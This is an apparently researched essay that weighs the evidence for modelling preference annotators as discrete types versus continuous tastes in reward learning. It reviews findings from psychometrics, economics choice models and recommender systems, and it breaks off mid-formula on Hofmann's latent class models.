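The sign estimator, proposed by Aouad and colleagues, needs only one anonymous comparison per person. It assumes that tastes are distributed symmetrically around their average. Under this assumption, two responses with the same average reward each win half of their comparisons, and raising one response's average reward raises its chance of winning, so the majority always prefers the response with the higher average reward. The estimator picks the reward function that agrees with the most individual choices, without modelling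 how often each response should win. For linear rewards, this recovers the direction of the average β. The error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/3), where n is the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about eight times as much data, whatever the number of features.

A normal distribution and a population of two types of equal size are both symmetric, but a population of two types of unequal size is not. In the example where 30 per cent of people strongly prefer Y, the sign estimator would wrongly choose X. Maximizing agreement exactly is also computationally hard, so the researchers replace the sign function with a smooth curve and gradually make it steeper.

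The test of the sign estimator used 200 personas, which GPT-4o-mini simulated from the survey answers of real Americans. The personas judged 43,834 pairs of chatbot responses, and their tastes were not forced to be symmetric. With 200,000 comparisons, the angle between the estimated and the true average weights was 63 degrees for standard reward learning and 41 degrees for the sign estimator. The estimate disagreed with the true average on about 12 per cent of pairs under standard reward learning and about 8 per cent under the sign estimator.

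The researchers also compared the sign estimator with the hard-clustering method of Chakraborty and colleagues, using five comparisons from each of 4,000 simulated users. Clustering with two types estimated the average better than a single reward model did, but three and five types did worse than two. Aouad and colleagues suggest that splitting the users left too little data for each type, or that the algorithm settled on poor solutions. The sign estimator was more accurate than clustering with two, three or five types, although it ignored which answers came from the same person. But it produces only one reward for everyone, so a developer who wants to personalize responses still has to model how annotators differ.

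## What has psychometrics found about types and continuous traits?

Psychometricians, who study how to measure psychological characteristics, have long had models for both types and continuous traits. Latent class models sort people into hidden groups, and latent trait models place them on a continuous scale. Chidambaram and colleagues cite the field as a precedent for using types to approximate a continuum, and psychometricians do sometimes use classes this way. They have also found that a latent class model's good fit is poor evidence that the groups are real, and that most psychological differences are differences of degree.

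### Latent classes and the Rasch model

The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld introduced latent class analysis in 1950. Suppose people answer m yes-or-no questions, with x_j = 1 for a yes to question j and x_j = 0 for a no. With K classes, a random person gives the answers x₁, …, x_m with probability

P(x₁, …, x_m) = sum over k of η_k × [product over j of p_jk^(x_j) (1 − p_jk)^(1 − x_j)]

As before, η_k is the share of class k, and p_jk is the chance that a member of that class answers yes to question j. The product expresses local independence, which means that a person's answers to different questions are independent once we know her class. Any association between answers in the whole population therefore comes only from mixing the classes. Suppose there are two equally large classes, and members of one say yes to each of two questions 80 per cent of the time, while members of the other do so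 20 per cent of the time. Half the population says yes to each question, but 34 per cent say yes to both, compared with 25 per cent if the answers were unrelated.

Latent classes can explain why observed variables are related. Goodman, in the volume edited by Hagenaars and McCutcheon, describes a second use, in which a researcher treats the observed variables as imperfect measurements of a hidden one. EM-DPO is closer to the second use, since it treats an annotator's choices as signs of her type.

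The best-known latent trait model for yes-or-no questions is the one that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. Each person has a position θ, each question has a difficulty b_j, and

P(x_j = 1 | θ) = σ(θ − b_j)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a person and a question in place of two responses. On a test, θ is the person's ability, and on an attitude questionnaire it is how strongly they hold the attitude. Local independence holds here too, but for people with the same θ rather than for everyone in the same class. *Local Independence and Latent Class Analysis* also describes a combination of the two models, in which members of a class share a continuum but can be at different points on it.

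In the Rasch model, the questions have the same order of difficulty for everyone. An unrestricted latent class model lets one class find the first question easier than the second while another finds it harder. Annotator types A and B from earlier differ in this way. A picks the briefer of two equally cautious responses more reliably than the more cautious of two equally brief ones, and B does the opposite. Data with such reversals can show that a single Rasch scale is wrong. Without such reversals, classes and a continuum are much harder to tell apart.

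### When classes and a continuum give the same data

Follmann (1988) proved in *Consistent Estimation in the Rasch Model based on Nonparametric Margins* that if abilities are bounded, a Rasch model for m questions is equivalent to one in which ability takes at most (m + 2)/2 different values, whatever the shape of the original distribution. Two values are enough for three questions, three for four or five questions, and eleven for twenty.

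To see why, let s be the number of questions that a person answers with yes. Multiplying the Rasch probabilities for all m answers gives

P(x₁, …, x_m | θ) = exp(−sum of x_j b_j) × e^(sθ) / [product over j of (1 + e^(θ − b_j))]

The first factor is the same for everyone, and the rest depends on the answers only through s. The distribution of ability therefore affects the data only through m + 1 averages, one for each possible score, and only m of these are free because the probabilities must add up to one. These averages are moments of e^θ under a reweighted distribution, so the quadrature argument from the previous section applies. K classes can match them whenever 2K − 1 is at least m.

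This equivalence requires that everyone answer the same m questions, that the Rasch formula hold, and that each question have the same difficulty in every class, so that the classes are points along one scale. An unrestricted latent class model can also match the continuum, because it includes these classes as a special case. But a Rasch model can't reproduce classes if the questions' order of difficulty differs between them.

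For example, three questions with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 can't distinguish a population whose abilities follow a standard normal distribution from one split equally between two classes with abilities of −0.91 and 0.91. Each of the eight possible answer patterns is exactly as likely in one population as in the other. In both, 15.8 per cent of people answer yes to all three questions. Surveying more people wouldn't help. With a fourth question, no two classes on this scale would fit, but three classes would fit perfectly.

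The two models still describe individuals differently, and the data don't favour either description. Under the class model, someone who answers yes to all three questions has an ability of 0.91 with probability 0.94 and −0.91 with probability 0.06. Under the normal model, her ability is probably around 0.96, with a standard deviation of 0.81.

Follmann used the equivalence to avoid assuming a normal distribution. A statistician can instead estimate a few ability values and the share of people at each. When m is odd, the maximum-likelihood estimates approach the true values as the sample grows. With enough classes, this method usually gives the same question difficulties as the standard method of comparing only people with equal scores. The classes clearly stand in for a continuum here, which supports part of the claim of precedent. But they help to estimate the questions' difficulties, whereas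 EM-DPO uses classes to decide which language model an annotator should get.

### Classes from a single population

A growth mixture model sorts people into classes by how they change over time. Each class has an average trajectory, and its members usually vary around it according to a normal distribution. In 2003, the psychologists Daniel Bauer and Patrick Curran fitted such models to simulated, non-normal repeated measurements from a single population with no subgroups. Models with several classes still appeared to be the best choice. The estimates within each class were largely uninterpretable, and dividing people into classes could hide real relationships with other variables or create false ones.

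A simpler case shows how this happens. Suppose a trait follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so most people have low values and a few have very high ones. A single normal distribution fits this badly, and two normal classes fit much better, for example one with 82 per cent of people around 0.62 and another with 18 per cent around 2.70. In a sample of 200 people, adding the second class raises the log-likelihood by at least about 30, while the Bayesian information criterion, which researchers often use to choose the number of classes, penalizes it by only about 8. A researcher could easily call these classes the "low" and "high" types, although the population has no gap or second peak.

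In *Statistical and Substantive Checking in Growth Mixture Modeling*, Muthén replied to Bauer and Curran by discussing new tests for models with several classes and arguing for checks against evidence from outside the model. His example used students' progress in mathematics from grades 7 to 10 to predict who would drop out of high school. Such a check can show that a class is useful, but it is weaker evidence that the class is a distinct group, because a continuous measure of progress could also predict dropout. Some later growth mixture models allow skewed distributions within each class, which removes one cause of spurious classes.

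EM-DPO is more prone to this problem than a growth mixture model because it allows no variation in preferences within a type. Adding types would improve its fit even if tastes were normally distributed.

Some psychometricians treat classes only as an approximation, which avoids the question of whether groups exist. Sterba, Baldasaro and Bauer (2012) studied models that approximate continuous differences of unknown shape with a few trajectory classes that have no variation inside them. Earlier research had found the approximation adequate, but only under narrow and theoretically ideal conditions. Sterba and colleagues found that it could get worse with smaller samples or when people differed along more dimensions. When the true distribution was modestly non-normal, whether the approximation was better than assuming a normal distribution depended on the distribution of people's differences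 and on whether the repeated measurements were binary or continuous.

This is the closest psychometric parallel to Chidambaram and colleagues' description of types as approximations to a continuous space. It is a precedent for using types this way, but not for relying on the approximation without checking it. Annotators may differ in their tastes for many features while giving only a few answers each, and the approximation tends to be less accurate under those conditions.

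### Taxometric tests

Since a good fit can't establish that groups exist, the psychologist Paul Meehl and his colleagues developed taxometric methods to look more directly for a boundary between groups. They call a group with a real boundary a taxon. They first asked whether people vulnerable to schizophrenia form a taxon.

One of these methods, MAXCOV, uses three indicators of the supposed taxon, such as three questionnaire scales. The researcher sorts people by the first indicator, divides them into successive intervals, and calculates the covariance of the other two indicators within each interval. Suppose those two are unrelated among members of the taxon and among non-members, but members score higher by d₁ on one and d₂ on the other. If a fraction p of the people in an interval are members, the covariance there is

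p(1 − p) d₁d₂

If the groups differ by 2 on both indicators, the covariance is 0.19 where 5 per cent of people are members and 1 where half are. The curve therefore peaks where the groups are most evenly mixed. If people instead differ along a single normally distributed trait, the curve is roughly flat.

Researchers used to judge these curves by eye. Since 2007, they have increasingly compared each curve with curves from two simulated datasets, one with a taxon and one with a continuous dimension, both matched to the real data. The comparison curve fit index is

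CCFI = distance from the dimensional curve / (distance from the dimensional curve + distance from the taxonic curve)

Index values above 0.55 support a taxon, values below 0.45 support a dimension, and values in between are ambiguous. In tests on simulated data, averaging the index over several taxometric methods was correct 99.4 per cent of the time.

Haslam, McGrath and colleagues (2020), in *Dimensions over categories*, collected 317 findings that used the index, from 183 articles. Of these, 240 supported a dimension, 53 supported a taxon and 24 were ambiguous. The average index was 0.40. It was 0.36 for normal psychological variation, such as personality and attitudes, and 0.42 for mental disorders, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

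The older methods found types much more often. Nine of the first ten taxometric studies of personality reported a type. Haslam and colleagues collected 185 findings from studies that did not use the index, and 107 of them (58 per cent) were taxonic, compared with 17 per cent of findings from studies that used it. For schizotypy, a set of traits linked to schizophrenia, 29 of 33 findings without the index supported a taxon, compared with one of 11 with it. The newer findings deserve more weight because, in simulations, the index shows no bias towards either types or continuous traits.

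The tests may miss small groups, but Haslam and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to explain the results. Larger samples produced dimensional findings slightly more often, and mental disorders looked just as continuous in clinical samples, where they are common, as in the wider community.

Six psychological variables met the review's criteria for plausible candidate taxa: alcohol use disorder, intermittent explosive disorder, problem gambling, autism, suicide risk and paedophilia. Most of these findings have been independently replicated only once. Findings for sexual orientation and religious fundamentalism were also mostly taxonic, but the replications for each came from a single article. Haslam and colleagues note that nearly all the candidates involve specific behaviours, preferences or beliefs, and speculate that people's experiences may sometimes push them into distinct categories.

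### Four personality types

The most prominent recent claim about types came from outside this tradition. *A robust data-driven approach identifies four personality types* (Gerlach, Farb and colleagues, 2018) analysed questionnaires from more than 1.5 million people in four datasets. Each person had a position in a space of five traits: neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Plots of one or two traits at a time showed no obvious clusters apart from a peak in the middle.

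The researchers fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the distribution as a sum of several normal distributions, and found 13 clusters. They then shuffled each trait separately across people, which keeps the distribution of every trait but removes the relations between them. Only four clusters had significantly more people near their centres than the shuffled data did. Ones and Wiernik (2019), in *On “New” Personality Types*, summarize their average scores, in standard deviations from the mean:

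| Type | Distinctive average scores |
|---|---|
| Average | All five traits within 0.60 of the mean |
| Role model | Neuroticism −0.70, conscientiousness 0.78, agreeableness 0.62, extraversion 0.52 |
| Reserved | Openness −0.77, neuroticism −0.54 |
| Self-centred | Extraversion 0.70, openness −0.75, agreeableness −0.56, conscientiousness −0.44 |

All four centres are within one standard deviation of the mean on every trait, and people within each cluster vary widely, so Ones and Wiernik reject the word "types". They attribute the clusters to relations between the traits, which make some combinations more common than others. For example, if two traits follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.3, there are 32 per cent more people around one standard deviation above the mean on both than if the traits were unrelated, but there is no gap between these people and everyone else.

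Katahira, Kunisato and colleagues (2020), in a commentary on *A robust data-driven approach identifies four personality types*, showed that a mixture model can find several clusters when traits are correlated and skewed. Correlation alone wouldn't produce them, because a single component can fit a joint normal distribution. They simulated two traits in a population with a single peak. The best mixture had seven components, three of which passed the density test. They did not measure how much skewness had affected the original paper's result, and Gerlach's group denies that skewness can account for it.

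Freudenstein and colleagues reanalysed one of the four datasets in 2019 and found that only 42 per cent of respondents belonged to exactly one of the four types. They also found more than four clusters in some of the other datasets. They accepted that the analysis had found four meaningful types, but urged practitioners not to use typologies. Gerlach, Revelle and Amaral (2019), in *Reply to: Four personality types may be neither robust nor exhaustive*, agreed with both the advice and the 42 per cent figure. They replied that they had meant only to show that some regions are denser than expected, not to assign everyone to a type. Around the centre of the reserved type, for instance, there were up to 75 per cent more people than in randomized data.

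Their own suggested rule would classify far fewer people. If a type includes only those within 0.8 units of its centre, the four types together cover 5 per cent of respondents, nearly all of whom fit just one type. A developer who trained one language model for each type would have no obvious model for the other 95 per cent.

Gerlach and colleagues also point out that continuous scores are imprecise. With a test reliability of 0.8, a person with an average score on one trait differs significantly from only 40 per cent of other respondents. Imprecision also makes types harder to identify. The extra clusters appeared in datasets with shorter questionnaires, and the researchers produced a similar increase in clusters by removing questions from the longest questionnaire. A method that infers types from a handful of comparisons could have the same problem.

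Northwestern University, where most of the team worked, announced the study under the title *Personality types are real after all* (2018). Gerlach was more cautious when Live Science interviewed him for *Are These Four Personality Types for Real?*, comparing the clusters to lumps in pancake batter and placing the types along a continuum.

### From traits to preferences over model outputs

Psychometrics supports using types to summarize a population. A developer can describe annotators by a few typical patterns without assuming that anyone belongs to one, much as a statistician can replace a distribution of abilities with a few values. The evidence for treating an individual as a member of a type is much weaker, and it doesn't support concluding that there are four kinds of people because a model was fitted with four types.

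How far this applies to annotators depends on how similar preferences are to traits. Haslam and colleagues did not review any area that covers choices between pieces of text. The closest areas they reviewed are personality, attitudes and response styles (such as the tendency to give answers that make a good impression), and the evidence for continuous differences is strong in all three. If people's liking for warmth, caution or detail in a chatbot reflects such characteristics, it probably varies continuously too.

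Preferences on a single contested subject could still form discrete types. A trait score adds up answers to many questions, which tends to smooth out its distribution, whereas a preference about how a chatbot should discuss religion may follow from one belief that people either hold or reject. The mostly taxonic findings on religious fundamentalism make this worth testing. Even if people do divide into types on one subject, that wouldn't imply that the same groups differ in their preferences for length or tone.

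The way developers collect data can also create types. Taxometric researchers worry about samples that combine people from separate sources, because such samples can appear to contain a taxon even if the trait is continuous in the wider population. A preference dataset that pools annotators who worked under different instructions could show two clear types for the same reason.

Researchers could apply taxometric tests to annotators by using several sets of comparisons as indicators, for example one set for each of three subjects. Each person would need to answer enough comparisons in every set to give a reasonably precise score. Taxometric findings also tend to come from large samples, with a median of about 960 people. Datasets in which most users cast only a few votes could include enough people, but they would have too few answers per person to calculate these scores.

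## What has economics found about segments and continuous tastes?

Economics is a closer precedent than psychometrics, because economists fit these models to choices between options rather than to questionnaires. Some economists treat types as real segments of a market, and others use them to approximate continuous tastes. The approximation can work well for estimating quantities that everyone shares, but it is less reliable for describing individuals. The number of types it needs also grows quickly with the number of ways people differ.

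### One integral with two mixing distributions

Both models assume that one set of preference weights β governs all of a person's choices. If P_t(β) is the logit probability of her t-th choice, mixed logit with a continuous mixing distribution gives her m choices together the probability

∫ P₁(β) × … × P_m(β) f(β) dβ

and latent class logit gives them the probability

η₁ P₁(β₁) × … × P_m(β₁) + … + η_K P₁(β_K) × … × P_m(β_K)

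The sum has the same form as the denominator in EM-DPO's E-step, and a computer can evaluate it exactly. The integral usually has no exact formula, so economists approximate it by averaging the product over several hundred random draws of β.

Train treats latent class logit as the special case of mixed logit in which β takes finitely many values, and recommends it for populations that consist of segments, each with its own preferences. Chidambaram and colleagues concede that annotators probably don't meet this condition. Another chapter of Train's textbook does use discrete points to approximate a distribution of unknown shape, but a close approximation may need many points.

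The main theoretical argument for mixed logit comes from McFadden and Train. Economists usually assume that people choose the option with the highest utility, and that utility depends partly on things the researcher can't observe. Ordinary logit is a restrictive version of this model. In *How to Model Consumer Heterogeneity*, Keane and Wasi (2016) give the example of Toyota introducing a new small economy car. If everyone puts the same weights on a car's features, logit predicts that the new car will take the same proportion of sales from luxury cars as from other small cars.

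McFadden and Train proved that, under mild conditions, mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model as closely as one likes. Their proof approximates utility by a polynomial in the observed attributes, with coefficients that vary continuously across people, then adds a small amount of logit noise. An economist who believes tastes are continuous can therefore use mixed logit without ruling out other patterns of choice.

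The theorem doesn't show which mixing distribution to use, or that the data can identify it. It also doesn't rule out types, since a discrete distribution with enough points can approximate a continuous one. McFadden and Train cite simulations in which latent class models with relatively few classes captured quite complex differences in taste. This supports Chidambaram and colleagues, although a model can match a population's overall choices and still describe many of its members badly.

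### From unemployment to market segments

James Heckman and Burton Singer made discrete types popular in economics in 1984, with a method for studying durations such as spells of unemployment. Suppose half of the unemployed have a 50 per cent chance of finding a job each month and the other half have a 10 per cent chance. In the first month, 30 per cent find one. In the third month, only 19 per cent of those still looking find one, because most of them belong to the second group. Nobody's chances have fallen, but a researcher who ignored the differences between people would conclude that long unemployment makes it harder to find work.

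Correcting for this requires a distribution of the unobserved differences, and Heckman and Singer showed that the results could depend heavily on the shape a researcher assumed for it. They instead used a distribution made up of a few points, and estimated the points' positions and weights from the data. In their simulations, this recovered the parameters that everyone shared, but not the distribution itself. Follmann later used points similarly to estimate the difficulty of test questions.

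Marketing researchers wanted the segments themselves. In 1989, Wagner Kamakura and Gary Russell proposed inferring them from purchase records, grouping households by brand preference and price sensitivity. A manager could then direct a discount at the segment most likely to respond.

Keane and Wasi describe latent class logit as arguably the most popular model of consumer differences for part of the 1980s and 1990s. It had an exact formula and divided a market into intuitive groups. Faster simulation methods later made the exact formula less valuable, and by about 2000 mixed logit with normally distributed tastes had become the most popular model among sophisticated users. In 1995, Terry Elrod and Michael Keane found that latent class models tend to understate how much consumers differ, so they fit worse than continuous models.

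### Variation within a segment

A mixture of normals keeps the segments but lets tastes vary inside each one:

f(β) = η₁ N(β; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + η_K N(β; μ_K, Σ_K)

Here μ_k is the average taste in segment k, and Σ_k describes how its members vary around that average. If every Σ_k is zero, the model is latent class logit. If K = 1, it is mixed logit with normally distributed tastes. Allenby, Arora and Ginter applied the idea to marketing data in 1998. *Revealing additional dimensions of preference heterogeneity* (Greene and Hensher, 2013) proposed a similar model that adds continuous variation to latent classes.

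A mixture of normals with enough components can approximate any distribution, and Keane and Wasi cite earlier work in which two or three components were usually sufficient. Such a mixture could describe a population with many annotators near type A and many near type B, without requiring everyone near A to have the same preferences.

This flexibility requires many parameters because each component has its own averages and variances. With 16 features, three components need 98 parameters if the weights are independent within each component, and 458 if they can be correlated. Estimation also requires simulation, and the researcher must still choose the number of components. Keane and Wasi suspect that these difficulties explain why few applied researchers use the model.

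### How the models compare on consumer choices

An earlier study of people's product ratings found that continuous models fitted the data better than discrete ones, but that the two were equally good at recovering tastes and predicting new ratings. Andrews, Ainslie and Currim (2002) followed it up in *An Empirical Comparison of Logit Choice Models with Discrete versus Continuous Representations* by simulating household purchases. They found much the same for choices, except that the continuous models performed very poorly when each household had made only a few purchases. This last result directly supports using types when data per person are limited, although it may not apply to continuous models with fewer parameters, such as low-rank ones.

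Keane and Wasi compared the models on real people's choices in two experiments, where respondents chose between two pizza delivery services. In one, 178 respondents made 16 choices each between services described by 8 attributes. In the other, 328 respondents made 32 choices each between services described by 16 attributes. The table gives the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalizes parameters. Lower values are better.

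| Model | Distribution of tastes | 8 attributes | 16 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logit | Same for everyone | 3,378 | 13,641 |
| Latent class logit | 4 segments; 6 segments | 3,115 | 12,118 |
| Mixed logit | One normal | 2,933 | 12,081 |
| Generalized multinomial logit | One normal, with a random multiplier for each person | 2,886 | 11,639 |
| Mixture of normals | 2 normals; 3 normals | 2,919 | 11,527 |

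In the smaller experiment, segments achieved 53 per cent of the best model's improvement over ordinary logit, while a single normal distribution achieved 90 per cent. In the larger one, the figures were 72 and 74 per cent. Segments would be ahead there without the penalty for extra parameters, which is larger for them because six segments need 101 parameters and a single normal with independent weights needs only 32. But a mixture of three normals, which allows variation within each segment, needs about as many parameters as six segments and fits much better.

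The normal distribution did badly in the larger experiment mainly because many people had extreme preferences. Of the 328 respondents, 27 chose the cheaper pizza every time, 24 always chose the one with fresh ingredients, and 62 always followed some other attribute. These 113 people account for 95 per cent of the mixture's advantage over a single normal. They look like natural types, though some may have followed one attribute because it was an easy way to get through 32 questions. Annotators who label long batches of comparisons may use similar shortcuts.

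The latent class model also produced a segment that may not exist, assigning 51 per cent of the population to a class with little interest in any attribute. Keane and Wasi suggest that either the task was so complex that people chose almost at random, or the model used its other five classes for people with distinctive tastes and put everyone else into the sixth. When they checked individual respondents, only 31 of the 328 (9 per cent) met their criterion for random choice, which favours the second explanation. A developer who read the fitted classes as kinds of people would have concluded that half the population had no real preferences.

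Actual purchases gave a similar ranking. Keane and Wasi studied 4,123 shopping trips on which 129 households bought frozen pizza. A model with five segments improved on the log-likelihood of ordinary logit by 1,486 points, but a model with normally distributed tastes improved on it by 2,554 with fewer parameters. A mixture of two normals fit better still. In that model, tastes for vegetarian pizza had two peaks, one for the majority who disliked it and another, which the single normal had smoothed away, for a minority who preferred it.

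In a draft of *Comparing Alternative Models of Heterogeneity in Consumer Choice Behavior* (2012), Keane and Wasi compared five models on ten datasets. The generalized multinomial logit had the best score on four datasets, the mixture of normals on three, and a model in which only the random multiplier varies on the other three. Latent class logit and normal mixed logit never came first. In the published version, they added a mixed logit that restricts the signs of some tastes (so that nobody prefers higher prices, for example) and reported that it also typically beats latent class logit and normal mixed logit.

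### Better fit without better forecasts

All of these scores measure how well a model fits people's sequences of choices, not how well it predicts a single choice. Hess and van Cranenburgh (2025), in *Model fit vs prediction performance*, explain the difference with two equally common types of people. One type picks option A nine times in ten, and the other picks it one time in ten. Models with and without types both give a stranger a 50 per cent chance of picking A. The model with types is better only at predicting repetition. If everyone chooses twice, 82 per cent of people make the same choice both times, as the model with types predicts, whereas the model without types predicts 50 per cent.

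Hess and van Cranenburgh divide a model's improvement in fit over ordinary logit into two parts. The first comes from explaining why a person's choices resemble one another. The second comes from predicting each choice better without using that person's other choices, and only this part improves predictions for people who aren't in the data.

*Flexibility without foresight* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes tests of seven mixture models on each of two datasets. One dataset contains 11,346 trips by 400 people, who could travel by car, bus, rail, taxi, bicycle or on foot. The other contains choices about COVID-19 vaccines by 2,147 people in Britain, who made six each. In every case, more than 90 per cent of the improvement in fit came from explaining the resemblance between choices made by the same person.

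On the travel data, mixtures predicted new people's choices worse than ordinary logit did. Mixed logit fitted the estimation data better by 986 log-likelihood points, but it gave the options that new people chose an average probability of 0.739, compared with 0.778 for ordinary logit. On the vaccine data, mixtures predicted single choices slightly better, but the gain was only 2 to 8 per cent of their gain in fit.

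The mixtures can do worse because one person's choices may be more alike than stable tastes of the assumed form would make them. For example, someone might drive every day out of habit. The model can reproduce this regularity only by exaggerating how much tastes differ between people, which makes its predictions for new people worse. The problem grew with the number of choices per person. When Hess and van Cranenburgh shortened the travel records, mixed logit predicted single choices better than ordinary logit until there were between ten and fifteen choices per person. Latent class logit did so for somewhat longer, so types were a little more robust here, but it also eventually did worse than ordinary logit.

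Once the models could use a person's own earlier choices, the ranking reversed and mixtures predicted better than ordinary logit. Their advantage grew with each choice observed. If a system will have no data on its users' past choices, knowing how annotators differ may improve the reward model's fit without improving its predictions for new users.

### How many types does a continuum need?

Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa (2022), in *Discretizing Unobserved Heterogeneity*, give the clearest defence of types as an approximation. They assume that people differ continuously and use types as a "dimension reduction device", with no claim that the types exist. Their estimator has two steps:

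1. Summarize each person by a few averages of her data, such as how often she picks the briefer response, and use k-means to group people with similar averages.
2. Fit the model by maximum likelihood, with separate parameters for each group and common parameters for everyone.

Unlike EM, this procedure doesn't regroup people after fitting the model. It requires that the averages differ between any two people whose tastes differ, given enough data on each. If the averages covered only choices about brevity, people who differed only in their liking for caution would end up in the same group.

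Suppose that people differ along d dimensions and have each made m choices. Bonhomme and colleagues prove that the average squared error in describing people by their groups is of the order

1/m + K^(−2/d)

The term 1/m comes from noise in each person's averages, and K^(−2/d) comes from treating everyone in a group as identical. The error in the common parameters includes terms of the same two orders, so when people differ continuously, grouping still requires many choices per person. The 1/m term has the same order as the bias from estimating each person separately, though it can be smaller in practice. In simulations of 1,000 workers observed for 5 to 30 periods, grouping gave less biased estimates of how past employment affects the decision to work.

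The other term shows how the required number of types depends on dimension. To make the K^(−2/d) term a hundred times smaller, which makes the typical distance ten times smaller, K must grow by a factor of 10^d. Dividing each dimension into ten intervals gives the same count:

| Dimensions of difference | Types needed for ten intervals in each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 100,000 |

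Suppose that each weight lies between 0 and 4. If that range is divided into ten equal intervals, each is 0.4 wide, and a type at the middle of an interval is at most 0.2 from the true weight of anyone in it. When two responses differ by one unit on one feature, a predicted probability of 0.50 could correspond to a true probability anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55. When they differ by one unit on each of the five features, the errors could add up to 1, and the true probability could be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.73.

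EM-DPO's experiments use four types, which would account for 94 per cent of the variance in people's tastes if those tastes were spread evenly along one dimension. If tastes were spread evenly over five dimensions, four groups formed by splitting two of the dimensions in half would account for only 30 per cent. Real tastes are rarely spread so evenly, and strong correlations between them would reduce the number of dimensions that matter.

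Bonhomme and colleagues also propose a rule for choosing K: use the smallest number of groups for which the spread within groups is no larger than the noise in people's averages. Suppose that annotators' probabilities of picking the briefer response are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and each annotator makes 25 comparisons. The noise in the observed shares then has a variance of about 0.0064. Three groups leave a variance of 0.0100 within groups and four leave 0.0056, so the rule selects four. With 100 comparisons each, it selects eight, although the population is the same and contains no types. Like EM-DPO's choice of K, the selected K doesn't count the kinds of annotators, but it does show how finely the data can divide people.

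This supports using a few types when data are scarce, because a finer division would mostly separate people by noise. But the appropriate number of types grows in proportion to m^(d/2), so with four times as many comparisons per person, it doubles in one dimension and grows 8-fold in three and 32-fold in five. There can soon be almost as many types as annotators, and grouping then no longer simplifies the model.

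Some economists avoid this growth with the discrete mixture model, which discretizes each taste separately. Hancock and Buckell (2025) revisit it in *A generalised discrete mixture model to better capture preference heterogeneity* as an alternative to latent class and mixed logit. In its simplest form, each weight takes one of a few values independently of the others. With ten values for each of five weights, the model covers all 100,000 combinations using 95 parameters, whereas a latent class model with that many types would need 599,999. The smaller count depends on independence, so this version can't represent correlated tastes. EM-DPO can't reduce its parameters this way, because each of its types is a whole language model rather than a list of weights.

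Grouping also helps when each person makes only a few binary choices. Economists who estimate each person separately may have to discard anyone whose choices all go the same way, because no finite weight fits those choices best. This would often happen with annotators. Someone who picks the briefer response 88 per cent of the time has a 53 per cent chance of picking it in all of her first five comparisons. Pionati's *Grouped fixed effects regularization for binary choice models* applies the estimator of Bonhomme and colleagues to this problem and finds that grouping reduces these losses, because a group's pooled choices are less likely to all go the same way. PReF's penalty on large weights serves the same purpose.

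## Do recommender systems support the use of discrete types?

Recommender systems suggest films, products or web pages, usually to people who have rated only a tiny fraction of them. A developer with a few comparisons per annotator faces the same problem. Some early systems sorted users into types, but the paper that Chidambaram and colleagues cite for this practice describes a different method. The field later moved mainly to continuous vectors but still used types to serve new users.

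### The cited method compares items

Sarwar and colleagues predict a user's rating of a film from her own ratings of similar films. In the version they preferred, two films are similar if the people who rated both tended to place them on the same side of their personal averages. If s_ij is the similarity between films i and j, the prediction is

predicted rating of i = [sum over similar films j of s_ij × her rating of j] / [sum of |s_ij|]

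If she gave 5 stars to a film with a similarity of 0.8 and 3 stars to one with a similarity of 0.4, the predicted rating is 4.3 stars. The calculation does not assign her to a group of users. The method's main advantage is speed, because similarities between films change slowly and a system can compute them in advance. On 100,000 ratings from the MovieLens website, its average error was 0.726 stars, compared with 0.732 for a method that looks for similar users. Sarwar and colleagues did not test a method with user types.

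They mention types only when reviewing earlier work. They write that clustering users usually gives "less-personal recommendations" and is sometimes less accurate. They also warn that it may hurt people "near the fringes of their assigned cluster", although the gain in speed may justify the loss. The citation therefore supports types as a computational shortcut that may hurt people like the third annotator, but it doesn't show that types are a standard approximation to a continuous space.

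### Clusters of users

A better precedent is *Empirical Analysis of Predictive Algorithms for Collaborative Filtering* (Breese, Heckerman and Kadie, 2013; first presented in 1998), which Sarwar and colleagues cite for the lower accuracy of clusters. Breese and colleagues applied the latent class model from psychometrics to users' votes and fitted it with EM, as EM-DPO does. They found three classes of television viewer, seven classes of visitor to Microsoft's website and nine classes of film rater.

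Correlation, a rival method, predicts a user's votes by averaging everyone else's, with more weight on people whose past votes resemble hers. Two users with slightly different tastes get slightly different weights, so there is no boundary between groups. A Bayesian network, another rival, predicts each item with a decision tree based on votes for other items. The table shows how well each method ranked items for a user, on a scale where 100 is a perfect list. The last column shows the scores for giving everyone the same list of popular items.

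| Data | Votes known per user | Classes | Correlation | Bayesian network | Popular items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 2 | 57.0 | 60.6 | 60.0 | 49.1 |
| Website | All but one | 59.4 | 63.6 | 66.7 | 49.8 |
| Television | 2 | 19.6 | 39.4 | 34.9 | 20.2 |
| Television | All but one | 16.5 | 39.5 | 44.9 | 13.9 |
| Films | 2 | 38.1 | 41.6 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Films | All but one | 21.4 | 23.2 | 23.5 | 13.9 |

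Correlation beat the class model in all twelve ranking tests that Breese and colleagues ran, and the difference was statistically significant in eleven. When only two of a user's votes were known, the class model did no better on the television data than a list of popular programmes. The film results are a little unfair to the class model, because the researchers trained it and the Bayesian network on only the 300 most popular of about 1,600 films.

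Classes did better when the task was to predict film ratings on a scale from 0 to 5. With two known votes, the average error was 1.13 for classes, 1.14 for the Bayesian network and 1.26 for correlation. With five known votes, the three methods were statistically tied. With all but one vote known, the error was 1.10 for classes and 0.99 for correlation. Going from two known votes to all but one reduced the error by about 2 per cent for classes and about 21 per cent for correlation. This comparison is approximate, because the tests covered somewhat different users and votes, but it fits the theory. A few votes are enough to find a user's class, after which further votes can't make the predictions more personal.

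### From classes to vectors

Other researchers tried to make classes more flexible. In 1998, Lyle Ungar and Dean Foster proposed clustering people and films together, so that two people could turn out to be similar even if they had seen different films of the same kind. Thomas Hofmann's latent class models, which he developed from 1999, let each user belong to several classes in part. If w_uk is user u's share in class k, and m_ki is that class's average rating of item i, the predicted rating is

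w_u1 m_1i + … + w_uK m_Ki

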